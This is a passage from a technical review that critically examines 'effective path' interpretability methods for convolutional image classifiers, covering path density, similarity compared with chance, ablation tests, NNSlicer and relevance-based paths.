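The same operation can merge class paths into an overall path. When Qiu and colleagues did this for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the overall path's density rose quickly as they added the first 50 or so classes and slowly after that.

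As classes are added, the density follows a curve between two extremes. It would rise in a straight line if every class had its own synapses, and would stop rising after the first class if all classes used the same ones. The formula for merging images also works for classes, with q now the share of classes that use a synapse. By 50 classes, the overall path should include about 92% of the synapses that one class in 20 uses, but only 39% of those that one class in 100 uses. The slow growth afterwards comes mostly from synapses that few classes use, which are the most class-specific part of the network.

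### Path specialization and chance

Qiu and colleagues use the term "path specialization" for the differences between class paths. Whether a similarity of 0.5 is low depends on what it would be for unrelated paths. Suppose two paths each contain a fraction d of a network's synapses, chosen independently and at random. A synapse is on both paths with probability d² and on at least one with probability 2d − d². The expected similarity is therefore about

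d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d)  (6)

Ecologists face the same question when they test whether two species live in the same places more often than chance would predict. *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of this formula for two different densities, p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂). The paper recommends subtracting this expected value from the observed similarity, so that a positive result means more overlap than expected by chance.

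LeNet's overall path has a density of 13.8%. Each class path lies inside it and can't be denser, so two independent class paths would have a similarity of at most 0.138/1.862, or about 0.07. The digits' paths do differ, but their measured average similarity is 0.5, roughly seven times as high. If the class paths are of similar size, each contains about two thirds of any other, and a synapse on one digit's path is, on average, also on the paths of six of the other nine digits.

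The neuron figures are harder to test without knowing what share of the neurons each class path covers. Chance alone would produce AlexNet's 0.362 if that share were 53%, and Inception-V4's 0.288 if it were 45%. A single image's path generally covers less than 5%, but a class path is the union of hundreds of such paths and could cover much more.

*NPC* reports both densities and similarities for individual images, which makes the comparison possible. The values in the chance column below come from applying formula 6 to the average density.

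| Network and data | Density of one path | Chance | Different classes | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, MNIST | 12.8% | 0.07 | 0.391 | 0.628 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 0.10 | 0.320 | 0.671 |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 0.13 | 0.300 | 0.478 |
| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 0.26 | 0.322 | 0.549 |
| AlexNet, house numbers, higher threshold | 64.6% | 0.48 | 0.754 | 0.783 |

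In every row, the paths of images from different classes overlap more than chance would predict, though only slightly more for the ImageNet network. The two AlexNet rows show why wide paths are poor at identifying a class. At the higher threshold, the gap between same-class and different-class pairs shrinks from 0.178 to 0.029. Gan and colleagues also explain that a high θ makes class paths overlap, so they are harder to tell apart.

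Formula 6 is a rough baseline because it assumes that every synapse is equally likely to be on a path, but density varies between layers. Suppose a fifth of a network's synapses are in layers with a path density of 50%, and the rest are in layers with a density of 4.75%. The average is still 13.8%, but two paths chosen at random within each layer would have a similarity of about 0.23 rather than 0.07. If a tenth of the synapses had a density of 90% and the rest 5.3%, the similarity would be about 0.43, not far below LeNet's measured average.

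Density also varies within a layer. The border of an MNIST image is nearly always black, and the trace never selects an input of zero, so synapses from the border are hardly ever on any digit's path. The paths of all ten digits therefore come from a smaller pool of synapses than the full network contains, which raises the overlap expected by chance.

A significance test wouldn't solve this problem, because almost any departure from the baseline would count as significant. The formula that Chung and colleagues derive for large samples gives a standard deviation of about 0.0014 for the similarity of two random paths with a density of 13.8% and 100,000 possible elements. The formula also treats elements as independent, but when a neuron drops off a path, all its incoming synapses do too. A better baseline would shuffle each path within its layers, or within the set of elements that at least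 one image uses.

Differences between layers may also explain why Yu and colleagues describe the critical paths of different classes as "almost exclusive". They refer to the later layers of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, where they keep 52 of the 512 filters in each layer for each class. Two random sets of 52 filters would share only about five, a similarity of 0.05, so chance alone would produce nearly separate sets. The seven earlier convolutional layers are left intact and contribute 1,152 shared filters, while the last six contribute only 312 for each class. Even if two classes shared no filters in those last six layers, their similarity over all the convolutional filters would be 0.65.

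## How does path density change with depth, architecture and training?

The overlap that chance would produce between two paths depends on how densely they fill each layer. Path density is the fraction of a layer or network that lies on a path. Qiu and colleagues define it for weights and for synapses:

weight density = Σ |W(l)| / Σ |all weights in layer l|

synapse density = Σ |S(l)| / Σ |all synapses into layer l|  (7)

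W(l) are the weights in layer l, S(l) are the synapses on the path in that layer, and each sum covers all layers. Neuron density is the same fraction for neurons.

Formula 7 sums over the layers before dividing, so large layers dominate the result. In the common single-processor version of AlexNet, the three fully connected layers contain 96% of the weights but only 8% of the synapses. AlexNet's synapse density therefore mostly reflects its convolutional layers, while its weight density mostly reflects its fully connected ones.

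Within a convolutional layer, weight density is at least as high as synapse density. Suppose each weight has n synapses, one for each position of the window. One selected synapse is enough to put its weight on the path, so the path contains at most n synapses for each of its weights. The full layer has exactly n synapses per weight, so its synapse density can't be higher than its weight density. Qiu and colleagues found the same order for ResNet-50 as a whole, which has only one fully connected layer, but the order could be reversed in AlexNet. If AlexNet's convolutional layers had a weight density of 60% and a synapse density of 20%, and its fully connected layers had 5% for both, the network's weight density would be 7% and its synapse density 19%.

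### One image, one class, all images

Merging image paths into a class path, and class paths into the overall path, can only raise density, and the difference can be very large. In the last layer of a network with 1,000 classes, one image's path leads to a single output neuron, so it contains at most 0.1% of the layer's synapses. The class path has the same limit, because all its images start at the same neuron. The overall path starts at every class's neuron and has no such limit. (It also follows that two class paths never share a synapse in the last layer, whatever the network has learned.)

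The densities that Qiu and colleagues report for five networks are for the overall path, at θ = 0.5.

| Network | Overall synapse density | As a share of selectable synapses, if half the weights are positive |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% | 28% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 34% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 44% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% | 83% |

The last column roughly adjusts for the fact that, after a ReLU, the trace selects only synapses with positive weights. If half of a network's weights are negative, its path density can't go much above 50%, however many images are merged. About four fifths of AlexNet's synapses are on no training image's path, but on this assumption well over half of those could never have been selected. Inception-v4's overall path would contain most of the synapses that the trace could select.

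Gan and colleagues' much lower figure, under 5%, is the share of neurons on one image's path. They also found that the trace needs fewer than 5% of the partial sums in the forward pass. It keeps only some of those, so one image's synapse density must also be below 5%. They used a higher θ, which makes paths larger. Qiu and colleagues found that paths at θ = 0.3 were about a tenth the size of those at θ = 1.0. Most of the density in the table therefore comes from merging images.

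Qiu and colleagues point out that the CDRP paper reported similar percentages for single images. The CDRP method counts channels, though, so the two methods' percentages would not be directly comparable even for the same image.

### Density and the depth of a network

The table shows no simple relationship between density and depth. VGG-16 has twice as many weighted layers as AlexNet but a lower density, and Qiu and colleagues don't explain why Inception-v4 is so much denser than the rest. Gan and colleagues say that tracing slows ResNet18 down more than AlexNet because the number of important neurons increases as networks get deeper. That comparison doesn't isolate depth, because the two networks also differ in their training images and in whether they have skip connections.

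Pooling might explain part of the difference. In a max pooling layer with 2 × 2 windows, the path continues through only one of the four inputs in each window, so at most a quarter of the neurons just before the layer can be on one image's path. VGG-16 has five such layers. The effect should be weaker in the overall path, since the maximum can fall at different positions in the same window for different images.

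### Density within a network

Qiu and colleagues found that LeNet's first convolutional layer has a much higher path density than the layers after it, which they take as a sign that early layers extract features that many classes share. In ResNet-50, the first two layers and the layers just before a skip connection are dense, which the researchers take as a sign that skip connections help effective paths to form.

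Part of this pattern follows from the way the trace works. For any layer,

synapse density = (share of the layer's neurons on the path) × (average share of their inputs on the path)  (8)

Both factors can be higher in early layers for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned.

The share of neurons on the path can rise as the trace moves back through the layers, because it starts from one neuron and fans out. Suppose every layer has 1,000 neurons, and the trace selects three inputs at random for each neuron on the path. The expected number of neurons on the path in each earlier layer is then 3, about 9, 27, 77, 206, 462 and 750. The growth slows because more of the selected inputs are already on the path. Random selection therefore puts three quarters of a layer on the path after seven steps, without any training.

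Real networks differ from this in several ways. In a convolutional layer, a neuron's inputs all come from its window, so with 3 × 3 windows a path can spread from one position to 9, then 25, then 49. Early layers are also much larger than late ones. VGG-16's first convolutional layer has 3.2 million neurons and its last has about 100,000, so a path can gain many neurons as it is traced back without becoming denser. The inputs selected for different neurons on the path may also overlap more than they would under random selection, which would be informative about the network.

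The second factor in formula 8 depends on how many inputs each neuron has. In LeNet-5, a neuron in the first convolutional layer has 25 inputs, while one in the second has up to 150. A neuron that keeps five inputs keeps 20% of them in the first layer and at least 3.3% in the second. The first layer can thus be several times as dense as the second even if neurons in both keep the same number of inputs.

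The same arithmetic fits the pattern in ResNet-50 quite closely. A neuron has 147 inputs in the first layer, 64 in the second and 576 in the third. After the first layer, the network consists of blocks of three convolutions with window sizes of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 1 × 1. Each block's skip connection joins the main route after the third convolution, where the next block's skip connection starts. The table shows the inputs per neuron in the network's last block.

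| Layer in the block | Inputs per neuron | Share kept if each neuron keeps ten |
|---|---|---|
| First, 1 × 1 | 2,048 | 0.5% |
| Second, 3 × 3 | 4,608 | 0.2% |
| Third, 1 × 1, before the skip connection | 512 | 2.0% |

The third layer has the fewest inputs per neuron in nearly every block, so it would probably be the densest even without skip connections. The difference in density between layers would be smaller if neurons with more inputs also kept more of them.

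Skip connections can themselves raise or lower path density. A neuron at the end of a block feeds both the next convolution and the next skip connection, and the trace can select it through either one. If a layer has 100 neurons, of which the next convolution selects 30 and the skip connection selects 25, with 10 in common, then 45 are on the path instead of 30, and the layer's synapse density rises by half. Inside the next block, though, the skip connection can lower density because the trace sometimes bypasses the convolutions. Measuring how much of the pattern skip connections cause would require a comparison with a similar network that has none.

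Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) ran into a similar problem in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, where they measured not path density but how much of a convolutional layer's input a simple linear decoder could reconstruct from its output. Across nine networks trained on ImageNet, recoverability generally fell with depth, but in ResNet-50 the type of layer mattered more. The convolutions at the end of each block, just before a skip connection, kept nearly all of their input at every depth. Recoverability depended mostly on how much a layer had to compress its input.

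To separate the effects of architecture and training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones and repeated the measurement on the same inputs. The difference between trained and random weights varied from network to network. Studies of path density could use the same kind of control. If an untrained network had the same dense first layer, the density would be weak evidence about learned features.

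### Shared and class-specific features

Even if training did produce the dense first layer, its density wouldn't show that classes share it. Suppose a network has ten classes and two layers, each with an overall density of 40%. All ten class paths could contain the same 40% of the synapses in one layer, while each contains a separate 4% in the other. Telling these cases apart requires comparing class paths layer by layer, or comparing each class path's density with that of the overall path.

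Yu and colleagues found more direct evidence that early features are general and late ones are specific. For each filter in a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they calculated the average activation for each class and how much those averages varied between classes. The variation was larger in later layers, where they found that most filters respond mainly to a single class. This measurement doesn't start from an output neuron, so a trace's fan-out can't have caused the result.

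To choose filters for a class, they multiplied this average activation by a "contribution index", which uses the gradient to estimate how much a small change in the filter's output would affect the class's logit. In one late layer, the filters with the largest activations for cats also tended to have the largest contribution indexes. As a further check, they generated images that maximised the output of the three highest-scoring filters, and these images showed cat-like patterns.

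The small networks that Yu and colleagues built from these filters work fairly well without retraining. They accept 98.6% of images of their own class on average and wrongly accept 11.0% of the others, and they take up 11.4 MB, compared with 59.0 MB for the full model. But nine tenths of CIFAR-10's images belong to other classes, so on a balanced test set about half the images that a network accepts would come from those classes.

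This experiment also provides less evidence about the early layers than about the late ones. Yu and colleagues expected the early filters to be general, so they didn't test whether the network could recognize a class without some of them. They used trial and error to choose the layer at which to start removing filters.

In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend in ResNet-50. For 50,000 images, they estimated how much each channel raised or lowered the highest logit, using a method in which the contributions add up to the logit's change from a baseline. They measured sparsity on a scale from 0, where all channels contribute equally, to 1, where a single channel contributes everything. Contributions became sparser from early to late layers and were sparser than activations at every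 depth.

Unlike a path, this measure has no threshold and includes negative contributions, so it avoids two of the trace's more arbitrary features. But it still traces influence back from a single logit. An early channel's influence passes through many later channels, which might even out the contributions in early layers regardless of what the network has learned.

*Understanding the Role of Pathways in a Deep Neural Network* (Lyu, Pang and Wang, 2024) traces pathways forwards through VGG-16 from individual pixels, and finds many in the shallow layers but only one or a few in the deep ones. The algorithm adds 1 to every weight so that pathways grow stronger from layer to layer, and it can also restrict them to channels that matter for classification. These choices may partly explain why so few pathways appear in the deep layers.

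### Changes during training

Tracking path density during training is a better way to separate learned density from the effects of the trace, because the architecture stays the same while the weights change. Qiu and colleagues extracted class paths from a ResNet at several stages of training and described three phases.

| Phase | Synapse density | Weight density | Similarity between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
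| 1 | Steady | Steady | Rises for synapses and weights |
| 2 | Falls quickly | Falls quickly | Steady for synapses, falls for weights |
| 3 | Stops falling | Rises slightly | Continues to fall for weights |

The fall in path density during the second phase is good evidence that training itself makes paths sparser. It does not show which layers become sparser, so the first layer could be dense because of either training or the tracing method.

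The set of merged images may also change during training. If a class path includes only correctly classified images, it includes only about one image in 1,000 when a network with 1,000 classes is untrained. As accuracy improves, the path includes more images, which should make it denser. This can't explain why density fell in the second phase, and if anything it would have made the fall look smaller. It might contribute to the rise in weight density in the third phase, but then synapse density should probably have risen too.

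Weight density can rise while synapse density stays the same if the selected synapses use a wider variety of weights. Weight similarity between classes fell at the same time, which fits Qiu and colleagues' view that different classes come to rely on different filters.

They call the first phase memorisation and the second compression, and connect both to the information bottleneck theory of deep learning. The theory describes each layer by its mutual information with the input and with the correct label, which is the number of bits the layer reveals about each. In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained 50 small networks and found that each layer's information about the label first increased, and its information about the input later decreased, which they interpret as the network compressing its representation.

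Saxe and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, argue that this compression is not a general feature of training. They repeated the experiment on a network with seven hidden layers and found compression when the neurons used tanh, which flattens out at −1 and 1. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, information about the input only increased. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same difference between the two functions.

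Their explanation depends on how researchers measure the information. A network without noise maps each input to an exact value, so the mutual information is generally infinite. To get a finite number, the experiment divides each neuron's range into intervals, or bins, and records only which bin the value falls into. As training increases the weights, a tanh neuron's values move towards −1 and 1 and end up in the two outermost bins. The bin numbers then carry only about one bit of information about the input, although the exact values may carry much more. ReLU values have no upper limit, so they don't bunch up in this way.

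Saxe and colleagues also found that some networks generalise well without compressing, and that others compress without generalising well. Compression still occurred when they removed the randomness in training that the theory had proposed as its cause. Networks did discard information about irrelevant parts of the input, but they did so while fitting the data, not in a separate phase afterwards.

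Later studies have not settled the dispute. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) cites a review by Geiger in which six studies observed a compression phase, six did not and nine had mixed results. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, chose their bins to suit each network's values and found that compression does not require a function like tanh. The amount of compression varied widely with the initial weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalisation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, for ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the interpretation depends on how information is estimated, and that one common method shows no interpretable pattern.

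The densities that Qiu and colleagues measured don't depend on any of these estimates, so their second phase doesn't depend on the theory being right. But it isn't evidence for the theory, because path density and mutual information can move in opposite directions. Suppose each of a layer's 100 neurons copies a different one of 100 inputs. Each neuron needs only one input, so the synapse density is at most 1%, yet the layer preserves all the information. If each neuron instead outputs the average of all 100 inputs, and the inputs happen to be equal, the trace at θ = 0.5 keeps 50 inputs for every neuron it follows. The density can then be as high as 50%, but all the neurons have the same value, so the layer loses nearly all the information about how the inputs differ.

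## Does the trace find the neurons that the prediction depends on?

A neuron is on an effective path because it supplied part of a sum. But arithmetic on a single forward pass can't show whether the network would have predicted a different class without that neuron. The usual way to find out is ablation, which means setting the chosen neurons or synapses to zero, running the image again and seeing whether the prediction changes.

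### Contributing to a sum and being needed

Suppose a classifier has two classes and four hidden neurons, with these partial sums for one image:

| Hidden neuron | Into "cat" | Into "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| E | 3 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0 |
| G | 0 | −6 |
| H | 0 | 8 |
| Logit | 6 | 2 |

The network predicts "cat". At θ = 0.5 the trace keeps either E or F, depending on the sort order. Removing that neuron halves the "cat" logit to 3, which is still higher than the "dog" logit, because the other neuron supplies the remaining half. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on the neuron the trace selected.

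G adds nothing to "cat", so no value of θ puts it on the path. But removing G raises "dog" to 8 and changes the prediction. G might respond to slit pupils, which this network uses only as evidence against "dog".

At θ = 0.9 the path contains both E and F, and it passes two natural tests. Removing E and F changes the prediction to "dog". Removing everything else leaves the prediction at "cat", by 6 to 0. But the second test removes G and H together, so nothing is left for G to suppress. So a path can pass both tests but omit a neuron the prediction depends on.

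In a deeper network, removing a neuron also changes the inputs to every later layer. If the neuron has a negative weight to a later one that was inactive for the original image, removing the first may switch on the second.

### The deactivation experiment

Qiu and colleagues report that accuracy drops immediately when they start to deactivate portions of the effective path, and they take this ablation as evidence that the path is representative as well as sparse. They give the result in a single sentence, next to the densities of the overall paths, without specifying the network, the share of the path they deactivated or the size of the drop. They also mention no comparison there with removing other parts of the network.

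Removing enough of any network lowers its accuracy, so the effect of removing the traced neurons should be compared with the effect of removing the same number of other neurons. It would be fairer to choose these from the active neurons in the same layers, ideally ones with similar values, than to choose them at random from all neurons. A random choice would include inactive neurons, and removing an inactive neuron changes nothing. If 60% of a layer's neurons are inactive for an image, a hundred random neurons include only about 40 active ones, while a hundred traced neurons are all active. The path would then look more important than the control even if the trace had picked active neurons at random.

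The control for synapses has a different problem. The trace selects almost no negative weights after a ReLU, so the synapses outside the overall path include nearly all the negative ones. Removing those would probably reduce accuracy too, since they include connections like the one from G to "dog". If so, the immediate drop in accuracy would not distinguish the path from the rest of the network.

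### NNSlicer's alternative

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamic Slicing for Deep Neural Networks*, object that effective paths may be incomplete because they leave out neurons and synapses with negative contributions. The paths may also be imprecise, since they include neurons that have a large value for any image and so do little to explain the prediction for a particular image.

NNSlicer takes its name from program slicing, a debugging technique that extracts the program statements that may affect a chosen variable. NNSlicer extracts the neurons and synapses that most affect chosen output neurons, in three phases.

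In the profiling phase, it runs the whole training set through the network and records each neuron's average value, ȳ. It only has to do this once per network. In the forward phase, it runs the image of interest and calculates how far each neuron is from its average:

Δy = y − ȳ  (9)

The backward phase starts at the chosen output and works towards the image. If neuron n is a weighted sum, the local contribution of its input i is

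contribᵢ = CONTRIBₙ × Δyₙ × wᵢΔxᵢ  (10)

where wᵢ is the synapse's weight, Δxᵢ is the input's distance from its own average, and CONTRIBₙ is the score that n has already received from later layers. The input's score then goes up by 1 if the local contribution is positive and down by 1 if it is negative. NNSlicer discards the size because different operations produce contributions on different scales. The slice consists of all neurons and synapses whose final score isn't zero.

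To keep the slice small, NNSlicer sorts each neuron's inputs by the size of their contributions and ignores the smallest ones, as long as their combined influence on the neuron stays below a set fraction of its value. Raising this threshold makes the slice smaller, which is the opposite of the effect of raising θ.

Zhang and colleagues also use a coarser unit, treating each convolutional filter as one neuron and averaging its output over all positions. A slice can therefore show that a channel responded more strongly than usual, but not where in the image.

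The difference from the backward trace is easiest to see on the neuron with partial sums of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.7. Suppose those partial sums average 1.4, 0.1, 0.4 and −0.1 over the training set, and the neuron's own score is 1.

| Input | Partial sum | Average | Difference (wΔx) | Local contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
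| 4 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.12 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | |

At θ = 0.5 the trace keeps only input 1. NNSlicer ranks input 2 first and input 4, which the trace would never select, second. Input 1 comes third because it supplies nearly as much for an average image. If NNSlicer may ignore up to 8% of the neuron's value, it drops inputs 1 and 3, whose combined influence is 0.1, or 5%, and keeps the other two with scores of +1 and −1.

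Ablation doesn't clearly favour either ranking. Removing input 1 lowers the neuron's value from 2.0 to 0.5, a larger change than removing any other input would cause. The trace accounts for the neuron's value of 2.0, while NNSlicer accounts for the 0.2 by which that value exceeds the average. If input 1 is large for every image, the case that worries Zhang and colleagues, it can't explain why the network classifies this image as a cat and another as a dog. But the network may still need input 1, for instance to keep the neuron above zero.

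Formula 10 can also miss neurons that have an effect. If the first average were 1.6 instead of 1.4, the neuron's average would be 2.0, so Δyₙ and all four contributions would be zero, even though input 2 would still be 0.7 above its average. Scores can cancel too. A neuron that gains a point from each of five later neurons and loses a point to each of five others scores zero and is left out of the slice, although it affects all ten.

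### Direct comparisons between slices and effective paths

Zhang and colleagues compared NNSlicer with effective paths in three applications.

The first was pruning, which removes part of a network to make it smaller. For each subset of CIFAR-10's classes, they ranked the synapses in each layer by how much they contributed to those classes and removed a fixed share from the bottom of the ranking. They then tested the remaining network on the same classes without retraining it. With 55% of the weights removed, the networks pruned by NNSlicer still averaged about 80% accuracy across the subsets. Removing the smallest weights, a standard method that ignores the data, worked well only up to about 45% of the weights removed. Accuracy was low when they pruned by effective path.

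Negative weights could explain this failure. If about half of a layer's weights are negative, ranking by effective path puts nearly all of them at the bottom, so pruning half of the layer removes them. The remaining network would have few weights that lower the scores of the wrong classes. Ranking by absolute weight size keeps large weights of either sign. This explanation is consistent with the criticism that effective paths are incomplete, but confirming it would take another experiment, such as adding the largest negative synapses to the paths before pruning.

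When Zhang and colleagues pruned more heavily and retrained the networks for one pass over 10,000 images, NNSlicer remained noticeably ahead. Part of its advantage comes from concentrating on the target classes. A version that ranked synapses by their contribution to all ten classes worked well only up to about 45% pruning, like the ranking by weight size, and the targeted version did much worse on non-target classes.

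The second application was protecting a network from theft. They hid the half of the weights that mattered most for the target classes, and an attacker tried to recover the network by retraining it for five passes over up to 50,000 images. Accuracy on the target classes stayed below 10% when NNSlicer chose the hidden weights. With every other method, including random choice, accuracy was above 30%, and it reached 90% with effective paths.

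Every method hid the same number of weights, so this test controls for size, unlike the deactivation experiment. But it measures how easily a network can relearn what is missing, not how much it originally relied on those weights. The figure for NNSlicer is also suspiciously low. An attacker with 50,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's entire training set, could presumably train a new network to well above 10%. The result may depend on the retraining procedure as much as on the importance of the hidden weights.

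The third application was detecting adversarial images, again on CIFAR-10, with a ten-layer ResNet. Zhang and colleagues trained a decision tree on 10,000 normal images to predict the network's class from the slice alone. They flagged an image as adversarial if the tree and the network disagreed. They repeated this with effective paths and with the raw outputs of the convolutional layers. The table shows averages over 17 attacks. Precision is the share of flagged images that were adversarial, and recall is the share of adversarial images that were flagged.

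| Input to the decision tree | Precision | Recall | Normal images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSlicer slice | 0.83 | 1.00 | about 20% |
| Effective path | 0.67 | 1.00 | about 49% |
| Layer outputs | 0.63 | 0.62 | about 36% |

The last column can be calculated from the other two, because each adversarial image in the test was paired with the normal image it was made from. For the attack that changes a single pixel, effective paths had a precision of 0.50 and a recall of 1.00, which means the detector flagged every image.

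Perfect recall is less impressive here than it sounds, because a tree that guessed at random among ten classes would disagree with the network 90% of the time and so catch 90% of adversarial images. The more meaningful difference is on normal images, where the tree recovers the network's prediction about 80% of the time from a slice, compared with 51% from an effective path. Slices therefore seem to contain more information about the class, or at least to hold it in a form that a decision tree can use more easily. This result is only weak evidence about Qiu and colleagues' own detector, which compares an image's path with a class path and doesn't use a tree of this kind.

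NNSlicer is slow. When it processed images one at a time, each took 39 seconds on the ten-layer ResNet and 553 seconds on ResNet18, nearly all of it in the backward phase. Batching reduced this to roughly 3 and 40 seconds per image. Zhang and colleagues estimate that building a detector for a network of ResNet18's size or larger could take several days on one machine.

### Paths chosen by relevance

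Negative contributions can also enter a path through relevance scores, which *NPC* and *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* both use. The scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation. This method gives the predicted class a relevance equal to its logit and divides that relevance among the neurons of the previous layer, then the layer before, and so on. In the version that *Path Analysis* gives, neuron j has a relevance of

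Rⱼ = Σₖ (xⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ) × Rₖ  (11)

where k runs over the neurons that j feeds into. Each of these neurons passes its relevance down in proportion to the partial sums it received, so the total in every layer equals the logit.

The last hidden layer feeds only one neuron with any relevance. Without a bias, formula 11 gives each neuron in that layer a relevance equal to its partial sum. Relevance-based paths and effective paths therefore include the same neurons in that layer if α, the share of the logit that each layer must supply, equals θ. In earlier layers, they can include entirely different neurons.

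Take the small "cat" network traced earlier, in which hidden neurons A to D have partial sums of 1.5, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.7 into "cat". Pixels P to S supplied A with 0.5, 2.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and B with 0.3, −0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Suppose also that C received 1.0 from each of P and S, and that D received 1.4 from Q. The pixels' relevance is then:

| Pixel | Through A | Through B | Through C | Through D | Total |
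|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Q | 1.20 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.70 | 0.34 |
| R | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |
| S | −0.05 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.23 |

At α = 0.5, each layer's selected neurons must have a total relevance of more than 1.0. The relevance method keeps neuron A in the hidden layer and pixels R and P. The trace at θ = 0.5 also keeps A, but the only pixel it keeps is Q, which supplied 2.4 of A's 3.0.

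In this example, ablation supports the relevance scores. Setting Q to zero lowers the logit by only 0.34, because Q also feeds D, which counts against "cat". Setting R to zero lowers it by 0.74, and setting P to zero lowers it by 0.69. The scores match these changes exactly because no hidden neuron switches on or off when one pixel is removed. In a real network, removing pixels switches neurons on and off, so the match is only approximate.

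With the layer-wide threshold, though, the path doesn't show where A's value came from, because R and P supplied just 0.7 of its 3.0. The trace does show this, but it leaves out any effects the same pixels have along other routes.

### Masking tests of relevance-based paths

*NPC* reports much more detailed ablations than the one for effective paths. The first sets all the neurons on an image's path to zero and counts how often the predicted class changes. The second does the same with all the neurons off the path. The third sorts each layer's path neurons by relevance, divides them into five equal groups and removes one group at a time. The table gives the percentage of images whose prediction changed, with α at *NPC*'s chosen value for each network.

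| Network and data | Neurons on path | Whole path removed | Everything else removed | Most relevant fifth of path removed | Least relevant fifth removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-layer network, MNIST | 12.8% | 95.8% | 1.9% | 99.1% | 49.0% |
| Twelve-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 20.9% | 100% | 0% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 17.9% | 100% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 22.6% |
| AlexNet, house numbers | 23.0% | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 16.0% |
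| VGG16, ten ImageNet classes | 41.1% | 99.3% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 6.2% |

The selection rule alone would produce figures close to those reported for removing the whole path. At α = 0.7, the path neurons in the last hidden layer supply over 70% of the predicted class's logit, excluding any bias. Removing them leaves less than 30% of that logit, and the test also removes the path's neurons in every other layer.

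The low figures for removing everything else are more informative, but that test also favors the method. Removing inactive neurons makes no difference, and removing neurons with negative relevance tends to help the predicted class. The rest of the network can also contain pairs like G and H, whose effects cancel when both are removed. *NPC* describes the effect of these removals as 0% to 3%, but its results for the ImageNet network are between 12.5% and 13.9% for three of the four values of α.

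The comparison between fifths is the best evidence, since the groups are the same size and all come from the path. In every network, the effect falls steadily from the most relevant fifth to the least relevant. Relevance is therefore a reasonable guide to what the prediction depends on. However, highly relevant neurons probably also have larger values, and the test doesn't separate the effect of relevance from the effect of larger values.

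For MNIST, the boundary of the path also seems to be in a sensible place. Removing the least relevant fifth of the path, which is under 3% of the network's neurons, changes 49% of predictions. There are about 34 times as many neurons off the path as in that fifth, and removing them all changes 1.9% of predictions. The boundary is much less clear for ImageNet, where the least relevant fifth is about 8% of the neurons and removing it changes 6.2% of predictions.

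The twelve-layer network gives the clearest example of redundancy. Removing any one fifth of the path changes at most 9.1% of predictions, and the percentages for the five separate removals add up to only 23%. Removing the whole path changes every prediction. *NPC* concludes that all the neurons on the path are important, but the results would look the same if the fifths could substitute for one another, as E and F can. If we ablated this network one neuron at a time, we might conclude that hardly any of its neurons matter.

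*NPC* also removed merged paths, using the same set of neurons for every image in a class. For MNIST, removing only the neurons shared by more than 90% of a class's images changed 73.6% of predictions, but removing all the others changed 59.8%, so this common core is important but not enough for the prediction. When *NPC* first divided each class into four clusters, the core grew from 10.4% to 12.2% of neurons. Removing it changed 88.1% of predictions, and removing everything else changed only 14.3%. The neurons a prediction depends on seem to vary between types of image within a class, which a single core cannot capture.

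### Suspicious paths

*Path Analysis* uses relevance to look for neurons that cause mistakes. It selects critical neurons with α = 0.7 and gives each a suspiciousness score based on how often the neuron is active when the network is right and when it is wrong. One of its three scores, Tarantula, is f / (f + p), where f is the share of misclassified images for which the neuron is active and p is the same share for correctly classified images. A neuron that is active for 60% of the mistakes and 20% of the correct predictions scores 0.75. The most suspicious neurons in each layer form a suspicious path.

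The paper alters correctly classified images to make the traced neurons more active, then checks whether the network misclassifies the images. It doesn't remove the neurons. The multi-stage version activates the path layer by layer while trying to keep earlier layers active. The best version of this method had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault, an older method that scores neurons without first selecting paths.

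This doesn't establish that paths are better than individual neurons. The paper also tested a single-stage version, which selects neurons in the same way but activates them all at once. Its best rate was 60.61%, well below DeepFault's, so the improvement seems to come mainly from the way the images are altered. Unlike ablation, the test also doesn't show whether the network relies on a neuron for ordinary images. If forcing a neuron to a high value causes an error, that shows only that the neuron can influence the prediction.

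Both relevance methods come from research on software testing, where researchers hope that test images covering more paths will expose more errors. Finding important neurons doesn't guarantee this. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on such methods and still lists the relationship between coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem.

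### Pruned paths and inactive neurons

CDRPs, the gate-based paths that came before effective paths, do have to reproduce the network's prediction. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, show that this isn't enough to identify the neurons the prediction depends on. A small part of a network can give the same output for reasons unrelated to how the full network produced it.

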